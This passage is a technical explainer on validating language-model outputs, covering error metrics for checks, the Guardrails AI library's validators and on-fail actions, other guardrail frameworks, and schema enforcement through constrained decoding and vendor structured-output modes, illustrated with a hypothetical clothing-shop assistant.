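# Output validation, grounding checks and re-asking in language-model guardrails

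## What output checks do and how their errors are counted

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise documents and fill in records, often without anyone reading the output first. A guardrail pipeline is the code around the model that checks its inputs and outputs. Validators check the outputs. A validator takes one output and returns pass or fail, often with a reason and sometimes with a corrected value.

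Developers of conventional software can do most of this checking before release, because the same request produces the same response. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, explains why that approach fails for language models. The same prompt can produce slightly different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A correct answer can also be worded differently from the stored one, so comparing the two texts fails. Providers also update their models, sometimes without announcing a new version, so old test results may no longer hold. Testing before release gives an estimate of how often the model goes wrong, but developers need to check the finished answer to catch a particular mistake before a customer reads it.

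Companies can be held liable for such mistakes. In November 2022 a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. A later German case did involve one. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that linked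 two publishers to scams, a connection that none of the cited sources made.

### One request through the pipeline

A hypothetical clothing shop has a website assistant that answers questions about returns. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, except on sale items. A customer asks about returning a jacket bought on sale.

The pipeline starts by assembling a prompt out of the customer's question, the shop's standing instructions and a passage of the policy, which a search step has fetched from the shop's documents. Engineers call the fetching retrieval. The passage is the source, meaning the text on which the answer is supposed to rest. The model then writes its answer. Another program has to read that answer, for instance to decide whether to show a "start return" button, so the instructions ask for JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields and values. The model returns this:

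```json
{
  "item": "jacket",
  "on_sale": true,
  "returnable": true,
  "return_window_days": 60,
  "message": "You can return your sale jacket within 60 days. Questions? Write to dana.r@example.com."
}
```

The email address belongs to another customer.

Before anything goes to the customer, the validators run on the answer, and if it fails one, the pipeline takes an on-fail action, such as blocking the answer, editing it, logging the fault or asking the model again. Adobe's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the checks in its ColdFusion web-development product, describes the same layout. Input checks inspect the user's message before the pipeline starts retrieval, and output checks inspect the model's reply before delivery.

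*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends that the program surrounding the model treat the model's text as data and accept a statement only on evidence the program can check, such as a quotation that occurs word for word in the source. The program may record the model's stated confidence but should not use it to decide whether to accept a statement. The paper also recommends distinguishing between a call that produced no answer, a reply in the wrong format and an unclear judgement, because each needs different handling.

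The shop's answer has several faults, and no single kind of check suits all of them. A format check compares the answer with a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields an output must have and which values each may take. This answer satisfies a simple schema because the JSON is valid, `returnable` holds true or false, and 60 is a whole number. A stricter schema could reject the 60 by capping the window at 30 days. But the shop does not take back sale items, so 30 would also be wrong, and the schema would need another rule tying `returnable` to `on_sale`.

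A personal-data check searches the text for information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one. It should find the email address, but deciding whether the address may stay is harder because the shop's own support address has the same format.

The two policy errors call for a grounding check, which compares the answer's statements with the source. Under the scheme in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the 60 days count as a numerical error, and the overlooked exclusion of sale items fits the misinterpretation category. A grounding check might also flag the email address, but not reliably. If the search step had retrieved, along with the policy, an old support ticket containing the address, the check could count the address as supported.

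Now suppose the shop cut its return window to 14 days last week and nobody replaced the policy document. A customer asks about a full-price coat, and the assistant answers 30 days. The JSON is valid, the message contains no personal data and the policy document supports the answer, so it passes all three checks. None of them tests whether the document itself is correct. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes more generally that retrieved documents can be stale, incomplete or irrelevant, and that retrieving a document does not by itself ground an answer.

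### Well formed, grounded and true

An output is well formed if it has the required structure and permitted values. It is grounded if the source supports what it states. It is true if what it states matches the facts, which in the shop's case are the rules the shop applies today. People often treat one of these properties as a substitute for another, and each substitution leads to a different kind of error.

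A well-formed value can be false. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, describes how Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight messages and calls from strangers between August and October 2026. They wanted refunds from an online pharmacy, a price for laser treatment or a used mountain bike. One sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash model gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. The number was real and correctly written, so a format check would have passed it. A personal-data check would have flagged it, but would also have flagged the pharmacy's real number.

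Grounded statements can be false as well, as with the 30 days from the outdated policy. A strict grounding check can also fail a true sentence. If the shop's assistant adds that the shop closes on New Year's Day, it may be right, but the check will fail the sentence because the returns policy contains nothing about opening hours. Commey lists "correct but unsupported" as a separate failure mode.

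An answer can be fully grounded and still be incorrect. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) measured how often this happened in four memory systems, which store earlier material and fetch it when a question comes in. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade another model's output, sorted the factual claims in each answer by whether the source evidence supported them. Depending on the system, 62.2% to 82.3% of answers were fully grounded, and 55.4% to 73.6% were both fully grounded and correct. The gap within each system was 4.5 to 8.7 percentage points. A perfect grounding check would have passed the answers in that gap because every checkable claim had support, but they were wrong or inadequate, for example because they left out items that the question asked for.

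Commey suggests that teams defining their checks translate a vague demand such as "accurate" into properties that a program or a grader can test: retrieved documents support all factual claims, dates and numbers match the source, and the system declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. These are good tests, but they don't check whether the source itself is true. That needs a separate process, such as making someone at the shop responsible for keeping the policy document current.

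### The measures of error

Validators make mistakes in both directions, and counting the mistakes requires a convention about what a check is looking for. Here the "positive" case is a bad answer. A true positive is a bad answer that the check flags, and a false negative is a bad answer that it misses. A false positive is a good answer that the check flags by mistake. The remaining good answers, which pass, are true negatives. Three rates follow:

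- Recall is the share of bad answers that the check flags: true positives divided by all bad answers.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good answers that the check flags: false positives divided by all good answers.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: true positives divided by everything flagged.

A check can have high precision and still miss most bad answers, or high recall and still raise many false alarms, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out. *TRACE* (2026) describes the easiest way to get high precision, which is to flag only a few blatant cases, but such a check lets nearly everything else through.

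Real checks can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so quoting only the better number would be misleading. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared automatic checks for invented figures with human labels on a 50-sample validation subset. The check for overt fabrication had a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 13.0%. Six of its seven false alarms came from answers that reproduced the source's numbers faithfully but in a currency format that triggered the detector. The check for wrong magnitudes had a precision of 95.1% but missed 46.6% of the errors.

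Before relying on a published figure, readers also need to check which case it counts as positive. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) builds a check much like the one the shop needs. A model scores each sentence of a support assistant's reply against a policy document, and a sentence passes only if it meets all four criteria. The guide reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 and concludes that the check accurately identifies hallucinations. But its code counts accurate answers as the positive case, so the recall means that every sentence from an accurate answer passed, and the precision means that about 3% of the sentences that passed came from inaccurate answers. A buyer would want to know what share of the hallucinations the check caught, which can't be worked out from either number.

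Many checks produce a score, and the threshold is the score at which the verdict changes from pass to fail. Suppose the shop's grounding check rates each answer from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported) and fails everything from 0.5 upwards. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, but not always. Some model-based checks output only a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", which hides the threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability the model assigned to that word, then varies the threshold to trace how precision and recall trade off. It also reports the false-positive rate, citing deployment experience in which false alarms annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

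### One thousand answers

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 answers and 5% of them are bad. The shop runs a check with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The check catches 40 of the 50 bad answers and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good answers. In total it flags 135 answers, and 40 of those flags are right, so its precision is about 30%. The other 865 answers go out to customers, and 10 of them, or about 1.2%, are bad.

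That last figure is the residual failure rate, the share of delivered answers that are still bad after all checks and retries. The calculation assumes that the shop withholds every flagged answer; asking the model for replacements would change the counts. Under this assumption, the check cuts the share of bad answers from 5% to 1.2%, but it also withholds good answers from 95 customers.

If the model improves so that only 1% of its answers are bad, and the check stays exactly as it was, the numbers look like this:

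| | 5% bad | 1% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| All flags | 135 | 107 |
| Precision | 30% | 7.5% |
| Bad answers among those accepted | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

Customers are better off because only 2 bad answers reach them. But the staff who review the flags now go through about 12 false alarms for every real fault, up from between 2 and 3. The number of bad answers fell by four fifths while the total number of flags hardly changed, so a dashboard that counts only stopped answers would barely show the improvement.

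The pattern follows from Bayes' rule. With *p* for the share of answers that are bad, which statisticians call the prevalence or base rate:

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates. For half of its flags to be right, the shop's check would need a false-positive rate of about 4% when 5% of answers are bad, and about 0.8% when 1% are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) analyzes the same relation for datasets that automatic detectors assemble, and argues that publishers of such datasets should report the prevalence along with the detector's error rates.

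Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. In the 5% case, the shop's check gets 895 of 1,000 verdicts right, while a check that passed everything would get 950 right.

Published tests have also found precision as low as the shop's, and rare faults are not the only cause. *HalluDetect* (2025) compared detectors of unsupported claims on a chatbot's answers in the legal domain. Two existing detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM2.1, had a recall of about 97% and 98%, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were right. According to the paper, the false alarms arose because these detectors, designed for single questions and answers, mistook the chatbot's suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks for unsupported claims. The paper's own detector filters out such remarks in several stages, and the better of its two versions reached a precision of 54% with a recall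 of 94%.

A test set can hide this because its builders choose how many bad cases to include. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a pattern-based check on 29 cases, many written to evade it. Those figures imply that the check caught 11 violations, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 4 clean drafts, so more than half of the cases were bad. If the recall and false-positive rate stayed the same where 5% of drafts are bad, only about one flag in ten would be right. Both rates may well change, since ordinary drafts differ from ones designed to defeat the check, and the paper warns against treating its figures as rates for real traffic. Measuring those rates requires a representative sample of real outputs.

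## Setting up validators in a framework

The shop's developers could write each check as an ordinary function and decide separately what happens when it fails. A framework gives all the checks the same interface, so developers can replace a check or change the response to a failure without rewriting the rest of the program. One such framework is Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library from a company of the same name. According to the project's page, *guardrails-ai/guardrails*, the library runs checks on a model's inputs and outputs and helps developers get structured data from the model.

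In the library's early versions, in 2023, developers described the output they wanted in an XML format called RAIL, short for "Reliable AI markup Language". Guardrails AI explains that a RAIL file set out the structure and types of the output, the validators and the corrective actions. For example, a field that had to contain two words could carry the attribute `on-fail-two-words="reask"`, which sent a reply of any other length back to the model. Version 0.2.0, which Guardrails AI (2023) announced on 7 September, gave equal standing to specifications written as classes in Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. Developers now mostly use Pydantic or plain Python, but they still specify what happens when each check fails, as they did in RAIL.

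### From reply to verdict

The library's central object is the Guard, which holds one or more validators. A Guard can call the model itself or take a reply that the application already has. According to Guardrails AI, it then runs a loop in which it parses the output, validates it and, if necessary, asks the model again.

When parsing a reply, the Guard extracts the JSON from any surrounding text, removes fields that the schema does not list and converts values to the declared types, so a return window written as the text "60" becomes the number 60. The Guard then compares the result with the schema. If a required field is missing, it ends the round without running the validators, which avoids slower checks on a reply that would fail anyway. A shop that wants to know how often its model gets the format wrong should count errors in the raw replies, because parsing repairs some of them before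 any check can fail.

Each validator receives a value and metadata. The metadata holds whatever the check needs for this request, such as the policy passage that the search step fetched. In Guardrails AI's *Validators*, a grounding check receives its source texts this way. The validator returns either a `PassResult` or a `FailResult`. A `FailResult` has an error message and, optionally, a fix value and error spans. The fix value is a corrected version of the text, and each error span gives the start and end of a faulty passage and the reason it failed.

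This validator for the shop rejects every email address except the shop's own:

```python
import re
from guardrails import Guard
from guardrails.validator_base import (
    ErrorSpan, FailResult, PassResult, Validator, register_validator,
)
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

SHOP_EMAIL = "help@shop.example"
EMAIL = re.compile(r"[\w.+-]+@[\w-]+(?:\.[\w-]+)+")

@register_validator(name="only-shop-email", data_type="string")
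class OnlyShopEmail(Validator):
    def _validate(self, value, metadata):
        strays = [m for m in EMAIL.finditer(value)
                  if m.group().lower() != SHOP_EMAIL]
        if not strays:
            return PassResult()
        fixed = value
        for m in strays:
            fixed = fixed.replace(m.group(), "[address removed]")
        return FailResult(
            error_message="The message contains an email address "
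                          "other than the shop's.",
            fix_value=fixed,
            error_spans=[ErrorSpan(start=m.start(), end=m.end(),
                                   reason="not the shop's address")
                         for m in strays],
        )

class Reply(BaseModel):
    item: str
    on_sale: bool
    returnable: bool
    return_window_days: int
    message: str = Field(validators=[OnlyShopEmail(on_fail="fix")])

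outcome = Guard.for_pydantic(output_class=Reply).parse(reply_text)
```

The `Reply` class is also the schema, and its last field attaches the validator only to `message`. In the reply about the sale jacket, the validator finds the other customer's address and returns an error span from position 68 to 86. Developers can also use ready-made validators. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 in June 2026, including ones for banned words, toxic language and competitors' names.

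### One faulty reply, eight on-fail actions

The setting `on_fail="fix"` in the code chooses one of the eight on-fail actions in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*. With the address validator on the jacket reply, they have these effects:

| Action | What the shop's program gets back |
|---|---|
| `noop` | The reply unchanged, with the address in it. The Guard logs the failure. |
| `exception` | An error instead of a reply. The program's own code decides what the customer sees. |
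| `fix` | The reply with a message that ends "Write to [address removed]." |
| `filter` | The reply without its `message` field. The other four fields stay. |
| `refrain` | `None`, Python's empty value, instead of a reply. |
| `reask` | A new reply from the model, which has received the error message in a new prompt. |
| `fix_reask` | The same as `fix`, because the repaired message passes a second run of the validator. If it failed again, the Guard would ask the model for a new reply. |
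| `custom` | Whatever the developer's own function returns after receiving the message and the `FailResult`, for example a standard sentence with a link to the returns policy. |

Each action responds only to the fault the validator found. After `fix`, the customer still reads that the shop takes back sale jackets for 60 days. After `filter`, the program still receives `returnable: true`, so it might show the "start return" button with no message beside it. A re-ask could also change the 60 days, but only by chance, because the error message is just about the address.

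The quality of a `fix` depends on the code that produces the fix value. Guardrails AI's validator for personal data does reasonably well. It replaces a name and an email address with the placeholders `<PERSON>` and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`, which leaves the sentence readable. A naive word filter does worse. In the Guardrails AI example, a validator deletes listed swear words, so "damn you!" becomes "you!", which passes the check but is no use to a customer. The library's `provenance_llm` validator repairs a reply by deleting the sentences it classifies as unsupported. If it worked perfectly on the jacket message, it would delete the sentence about 60 days and leave only the invitation to write to another customer. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* warns that some validators have no fix value, so developers need to look at a validator's code before choosing `fix`.

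A Guard can re-ask only if the developer gives it the original messages and access to a model, and allows at least one retry. The new reply may pass validation without doing what the user asked. In one Guardrails AI example, the user asks GPT-4o mini to make up a person and an email address, and the personal-data validator rejects the result. On the second attempt, the model writes a profile with `<PERSON>` for the name and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` for the address. This profile passes without the invented name and address the user wanted, although the first one may not have harmed anyone's privacy.

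Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for anything beyond a simple application. Its guide *Error and Remediation* explains that an exception lets the application take a different path depending on which validators failed and how. The shop could answer a leaked address with a standard message and an alert to staff, but respond to a wrong return window by asking the model again. Exceptions also work on replies that the program displays while the model is still writing, whereas most of the other actions do not, according to the same guide. However, developers have to write and test the error handling themselves.

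### When several validators fail at once

Suppose the shop attaches a second validator to `message`, a grounding check set to `reask`, and keeps the address check on `fix`. The jacket message fails both. The Guard can't deliver the repaired message and also replace it, so it needs an order of precedence. When it runs validators concurrently, Guardrails AI gives this order:

1. `exception` stops everything as soon as its validator fails.
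2. `filter` and `refrain` come next. If both apply, the validator that finishes first decides.
3. `reask` follows, and the Guard combines all the re-ask requests for the field.
4. `fix` comes last, and the Guard merges all the repaired versions of the text.

The commit *Merge pull request #1088 from guardrails-ai/docs/on-fail-docs-update* shows the same list in the project repository's file on concurrency. `noop` has no place in the order because it changes nothing. `fix_reask` counts as a `fix` if the repaired text passes and as a `reask` if it does not, and the Guard classifies a `custom` function by what it returns. So the jacket message goes back to the model, and the Guard discards the version with the address removed. The ranking applies within each field, so a failed check on `return_window_days` would lead to its own action. If that action is an exception, it halts the whole run.

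This order holds only for concurrent validation. In a synchronous run, the Guard runs the validators and applies their actions in the order the developer defined. The `AsyncGuard` class always validates concurrently. The ordinary `Guard` does so only if its settings allow it and Python's event loop, which schedules concurrent tasks, is available and not already running. Otherwise it runs synchronously, and the sample output in the Guardrails AI guide to on-fail actions includes a warning that this has happened. The same configuration could therefore handle a double failure differently on a developer's laptop and on the shop's server. Developers who depend on a particular order should choose `AsyncGuard` or test the double failure on the system that will serve customers.

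Guardrails AI warns that the merging algorithm can produce unexpected results when replacements overlap. For example, if the shop adds the library's personal-data validator with `fix`, both validators will rewrite the same 18 characters, one to `[address removed]` and the other to `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`.

### Traps in the documentation

The most serious trap is relying on the default action for failed validation. A code comment in the Guardrails AI how-to guide gives `noop` as the default, but version 0.6.0 changed it to `exception`. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.6.0* explains that the old default confused new users, who could not tell whether their validators were working. Under `noop`, the Guard sets `validation_passed` to false but returns the original text as `validated_output`, so a program that reads the text without checking `validation_passed` will send the faulty reply to the customer.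 Older versions still default to `noop`, and the project's 2024 *Validator Template*, a starting point for people who write their own validators, also documents `on_fail="noop"`. Setting the action explicitly on every validator is the safest course.

The sample code contains errors that developers could copy without noticing. The swear-word example defines a method called `validate`, although Guardrails AI tells developers to implement `_validate` instead. It also deletes the offending word before composing the error message, so the message would quote the reply as " you!" and list both banned words without showing which of them the reply contained.

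A 2025 version of Guardrails AI's *Custom Validators* has several more:

- One validator passes its repaired text under the name `on_fix`, while the library expects `fix_value`, so the repair does not reach the `fix` action.
- Even under the right name, the repair would not match the check. The check looks for "butt" anywhere in the text and would flag "the top button is missing", an ordinary sentence in a clothing shop. The repair removes only whole words, so it would return the sentence unchanged.
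- A validator that asks a language model for a toxicity score from 0 to 100 has a default threshold of 70. The usage example sets the threshold to 0.8, and every reply with a score of 1 or more would fail.
- When a score is too high, the error message describes it as below the threshold. A re-ask would pass this false explanation on to the model.

Other instructions are out of date. Guardrails AI still says it automatically retries calls to OpenAI that fail because of timeouts or rate limits, but its description of the validation loop says that version 0.5.0 removed these retries. Older guides install validators with the command `guardrails hub install` and import them from `guardrails.hub`. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* replaces both steps, because validators are now ordinary Python packages with names such as `guardrails-ai-detect-pii`. It gives 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff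 for the old registry.

Developers can add several validators by chaining calls to `use` or with a single call to `use_many`. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI model gateway that integrates the library, reports that in version 0.9.3 chained calls overwrite each other, which could silently remove a check. Developers can catch most of these problems before release by sending one known bad reply and one known good reply for every validator through the finished Guard and checking the results.

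### Other frameworks, and when a plain schema is enough

A plain Pydantic model is enough if only a program reads the output and the rules concern single fields or simple relations between fields. With the 30-day cap and the sale-item rule described earlier, Pydantic would raise an error on the jacket reply, and a few lines of ordinary code could handle that error. Developers can also write an email check in Pydantic. A framework becomes useful when they want ready-made detectors, different actions for different failures or a shared log.

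Pydantic also offers an intermediate option for developers who use its agent framework, Pydantic AI. A guard there can be a function that returns true to allow an output and false to block it. The sample guard for personal data blocks any output that contains the letters "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number. It would miss a number that appears without the label, and it would block a harmless warning never to share one's SSN. The function is easy to write and attach, but the developer still has to supply a good detector.

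OpenAI's Guardrails library suits teams that already call models through OpenAI's software and mainly want to block violations. Developers choose the checks in a configuration file and replace the usual OpenAI client with one that runs them on every call. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation triggers a tripwire, which raises an exception by default, but developers can suppress the exception and handle the result themselves. The library also has a testing tool, described in OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*. Developers label sample texts with the guardrails that each should trigger, and the tool calculates precision and recall. It can also compare several models as graders and measure how much time the checks add. A shop could use the tool to test its checks on its own replies.

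NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails calls its checks rails, and its output rails check the model's reply. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, since version 0.24.0 rails have been able to return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform. In Guardrails AI, by contrast, the validator reports a fault and the developer's `on_fail` setting determines what happens next. This makes it easier to apply the same detector strictly in one place and leniently in another. NeMo is the better fit for applications that need rules for the whole conversation, because developers can script the dialogue in NeMo's own language, Colang, and place rails on both the user's messages and the replies. Developers can also combine the two libraries, since NVIDIA's *Guardrails AI* shows how to run Guardrails AI validators as NeMo rails.

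The same NeMo release fixed cases in which a check that had not worked looked like a pass. Some content-safety rails had counted a response they could not parse as a successful check, and the server's checking service could return a pass when the requested rails could not run on the messages. Both cases now produce an error. By design, a list with neither user nor assistant messages still returns "PASSED" although no rail has run, according to NVIDIA's *Check Messages*. Whichever framework the shop picks, its developers should find out what a check returns when it crashes, times out or receives nothing to examine.

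## Checking format and field values

Checks on format and field values need no source document and no second model, only ordinary code. They run in layers because a program can test a value only after it has found the field, and can find the field only after it has parsed the text. This Pydantic class holds the shop's rules for all the layers:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field, model_validator

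class Reply(BaseModel):
    item: str = Field(pattern=r"^[a-z][a-z -]*$", max_length=40)
    on_sale: bool
    returnable: bool
    return_window_days: int | None = Field(ge=1, le=90)
    message: str = Field(min_length=20, max_length=300)

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def fields_agree(self):
        if self.on_sale and self.returnable:
            raise ValueError("Sale items are not returnable.")
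        if self.returnable != (self.return_window_days is not None):
            raise ValueError("Give a window only for returnable items.")
        return self
```

The reply about the sale jacket fares as follows:

| Layer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Is the text valid JSON? | Pass |
| Presence | Are all five fields there? | Pass |
| Types | Does each field hold text, a true/false value or a whole number, as declared? | Pass |
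| Patterns, lengths, ranges | Does each value stay within its limits? | Pass: "jacket" fits the pattern, the message has 87 characters, and 60 lies between 1 and 90 |
| Agreement | Are the fields consistent with each other? | Fail: `on_sale` and `returnable` are both true |

The range of 1 to 90 days allows for longer return windows at Christmas. It would exclude errors such as 600 or -30, but 60 is plausible and passes, so only the last layer stops this reply.

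Each layer has its own pitfalls. Like the Guard, Pydantic by default accepts the text "60" as a number but rejects "60 days". Patterns can reject good values. If the pattern for `item` didn't allow hyphens, the check would reject "t-shirt". *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives a real case in which identifiers had to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but fails the pattern.

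Pydantic runs a function like `fields_agree` only after every field has passed its own checks. If the jacket message had also been too long, the error would have mentioned only the length, and the sale-item fault could not have appeared until a later attempt. The function also relies on the values the model wrote. If the model had written `"on_sale": false`, the whole reply would have passed, so the shop should take that value from its product database. The message can also contradict the fields. The shop can reduce that risk by having its program insert the number of days into a fixed sentence.

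### Blocking faults while the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents many format faults from occurring at all. A model writes its text in fragments called tokens. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop:

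1. The engine, which has turned the schema into a grammar, updates its position in that grammar with the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, with a 1 for every token that could continue a valid output and a 0 for every other token.
3. The model computes its scores for the next token.
4. The engine uses the mask to rule out the tokens marked 0, and the software picks from the rest.
5. The loop repeats until the software picks the token that ends the output.

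With *p*(*t*) for the model's probability of token *t* and *m*(*t*) for its mask value, the new probability is

*p*′(*t*) = *m*(*t*) *p*(*t*) ÷ Σ *m*(*u*) *p*(*u*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. Suppose the model has just written `"returnable":` and gives a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark (the start of "yes"), 0.3 to `true` and 0.2 to `false`. The mask rules out the quotation mark, which leaves `true` with 0.6 and `false` with 0.4. The field will now have the right type. But `true` is still one and a half times as likely as `false`, and for a sale jacket it is wrong.

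Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured both effects on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Four of the five broke the schema on one to three of 14 tasks without masking, and masking made every output valid. Two models had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", and masking made them write correct numbers. Another task required calling a search function and then an email function. The smallest model called only the search function, and masking didn't fix this because the schema accepted a list with one call. A slightly larger model made both calls under masking, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

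Rules that connect fields usually need a check after the reply is generated. `fields_agree` is Python code that Pydantic does not translate into the schema, so the engine never receives the rule. Developers could put the sale-item rule in the schema by allowing two forms of reply, one of which pairs `on_sale: true` with `returnable: false`. That does not work for a rule that depends on outside records, such as whether an order number exists, and it quickly becomes impractical for arithmetic, such as whether a refund equals the sum of the item prices.

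### What the vendors' modes enforce

Developers who call a vendor's model can switch on constrained output with a setting. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* distinguishes the mode of that name from the more basic JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not agreement with a schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states that its mode works by constrained decoding. Each vendor supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and the parts differ:

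| Rule in the shop's schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fields present, types right | Enforced | Enforced |
| `item` fits its pattern | Enforced | Enforced for simple patterns |
| Window between 1 and 90 | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Message of 20 to 300 characters | Not among the supported constraints | Not enforced |
| `fields_agree` | Outside the schema | Outside the schema |

Anthropic's service returns an error if a developer sends it a schema with a numerical range. Most of the company's helper libraries avoid this by moving the range into the field's description, where the model can read it but the engine does not enforce it. Whether the range is checked afterwards depends on the helper. The Python helper for Pydantic classes checks the finished reply against the original schema, but a TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas does not.

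Replies can break even the supported rules. A model that refuses a request for safety reasons may answer outside the schema, and a reply that reaches its token limit may stop in the middle of the JSON. The program therefore has to check each reply's status before parsing it. Anthropic also warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation.

OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. If a customer writes only "hello", the model still has to put something in `item`. OpenAI's mode requires every field to be present but lets developers permit `null`, JSON's empty value, and the shop should permit it for `item`. The class above already permits it for `return_window_days`, because a sale jacket has no return window.

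### Which schemas the engines can handle

An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on a collection of 9,558 real schemas, leaving out the very easiest and hardest. For each system they counted the schemas it accepted and the schemas for which it then produced valid output. On simple function-call schemas, the six systems produced valid output for 86% to 96%. On schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields, the differences were large:

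| System | Schemas accepted | Valid output |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI's mode | 9% | 9% |
| No constraint | 100% | 13% |

OpenAI's mode rejected most of these schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted the most schemas but enforced them loosely. In a separate test of 45 groups of schema features, it let invalid output through at least once in 38 groups, compared with one for Guidance. Outlines failed many cases by exceeding the 40-second time limit.

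These results date from January 2025, and the systems have changed since. In Chavan's tests of September 2026, Outlines and XGrammar both produced valid output on all 14 tasks, although those tasks were far simpler than the hardest GitHub schemas. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average and up to 19.5 seconds. Preparation happens before the first token, so a customer would notice the longer delay. Anthropic's service stores the prepared grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so most of the delay occurs on the first request.

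Large schemas also cause failures in ordinary use. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, collected 93,695 model replies from users of a web-scraping library in mid-2025, most of them from GPT-4o mini. Of these replies, 96.5% fitted their schemas. The rate fell from 98% to 20% for schemas with seven or more levels of nesting, and to about 65% for those with 200 or more keys. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, gave company filings and a schema of 369 fields to six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and got no valid output from any of them. They found that the number of fields and the length of the output predicted failure better than the depth of nesting did. The shop's schema, with five fields, is far below these sizes, but a team with hundreds of fields may want to split the job into several requests.

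### Whether a required format makes answers worse

A mask limits which tokens the model can use, so it might also affect the quality of the answer. The evidence suggests that structured output makes weaker models' answers worse but has little or no effect on the strongest models. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, with four output formats. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost accuracy in most of the combinations tested when the prompt asked for structured output. This happened with or without constrained decoding, so the mask can't be the main cause. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy.

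*The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that this happens because a small model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach an answer, and a rigid schema gives it no good place for them. The model then gives a wrong answer in a valid format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise reports that the same format can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. It also cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that other differences between the prompts caused some of the earlier losses.

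Not every test with a small model showed a drop in score. Geng and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, and constrained decoding raised its score from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Their format put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could still work through the problem.

*The Format Tax* reports that models regained most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely before producing the structured output, either by using a second call for the output or through extended thinking. Anthropic's mode allows this because the grammar applies only to the final reply, not to the thinking before it. The company advises against adding a field for step-by-step reasoning because such a field can lead the model to refuse.

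A valid format is weak evidence that the content is right. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders. With a schema enforced, three models produced valid output every time, but the orders had the right meaning in 81.3% of cases for GPT-OSS 120B, 36.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0% for Gemma 2 2B.

### How replies fail when the schema is only in the prompt

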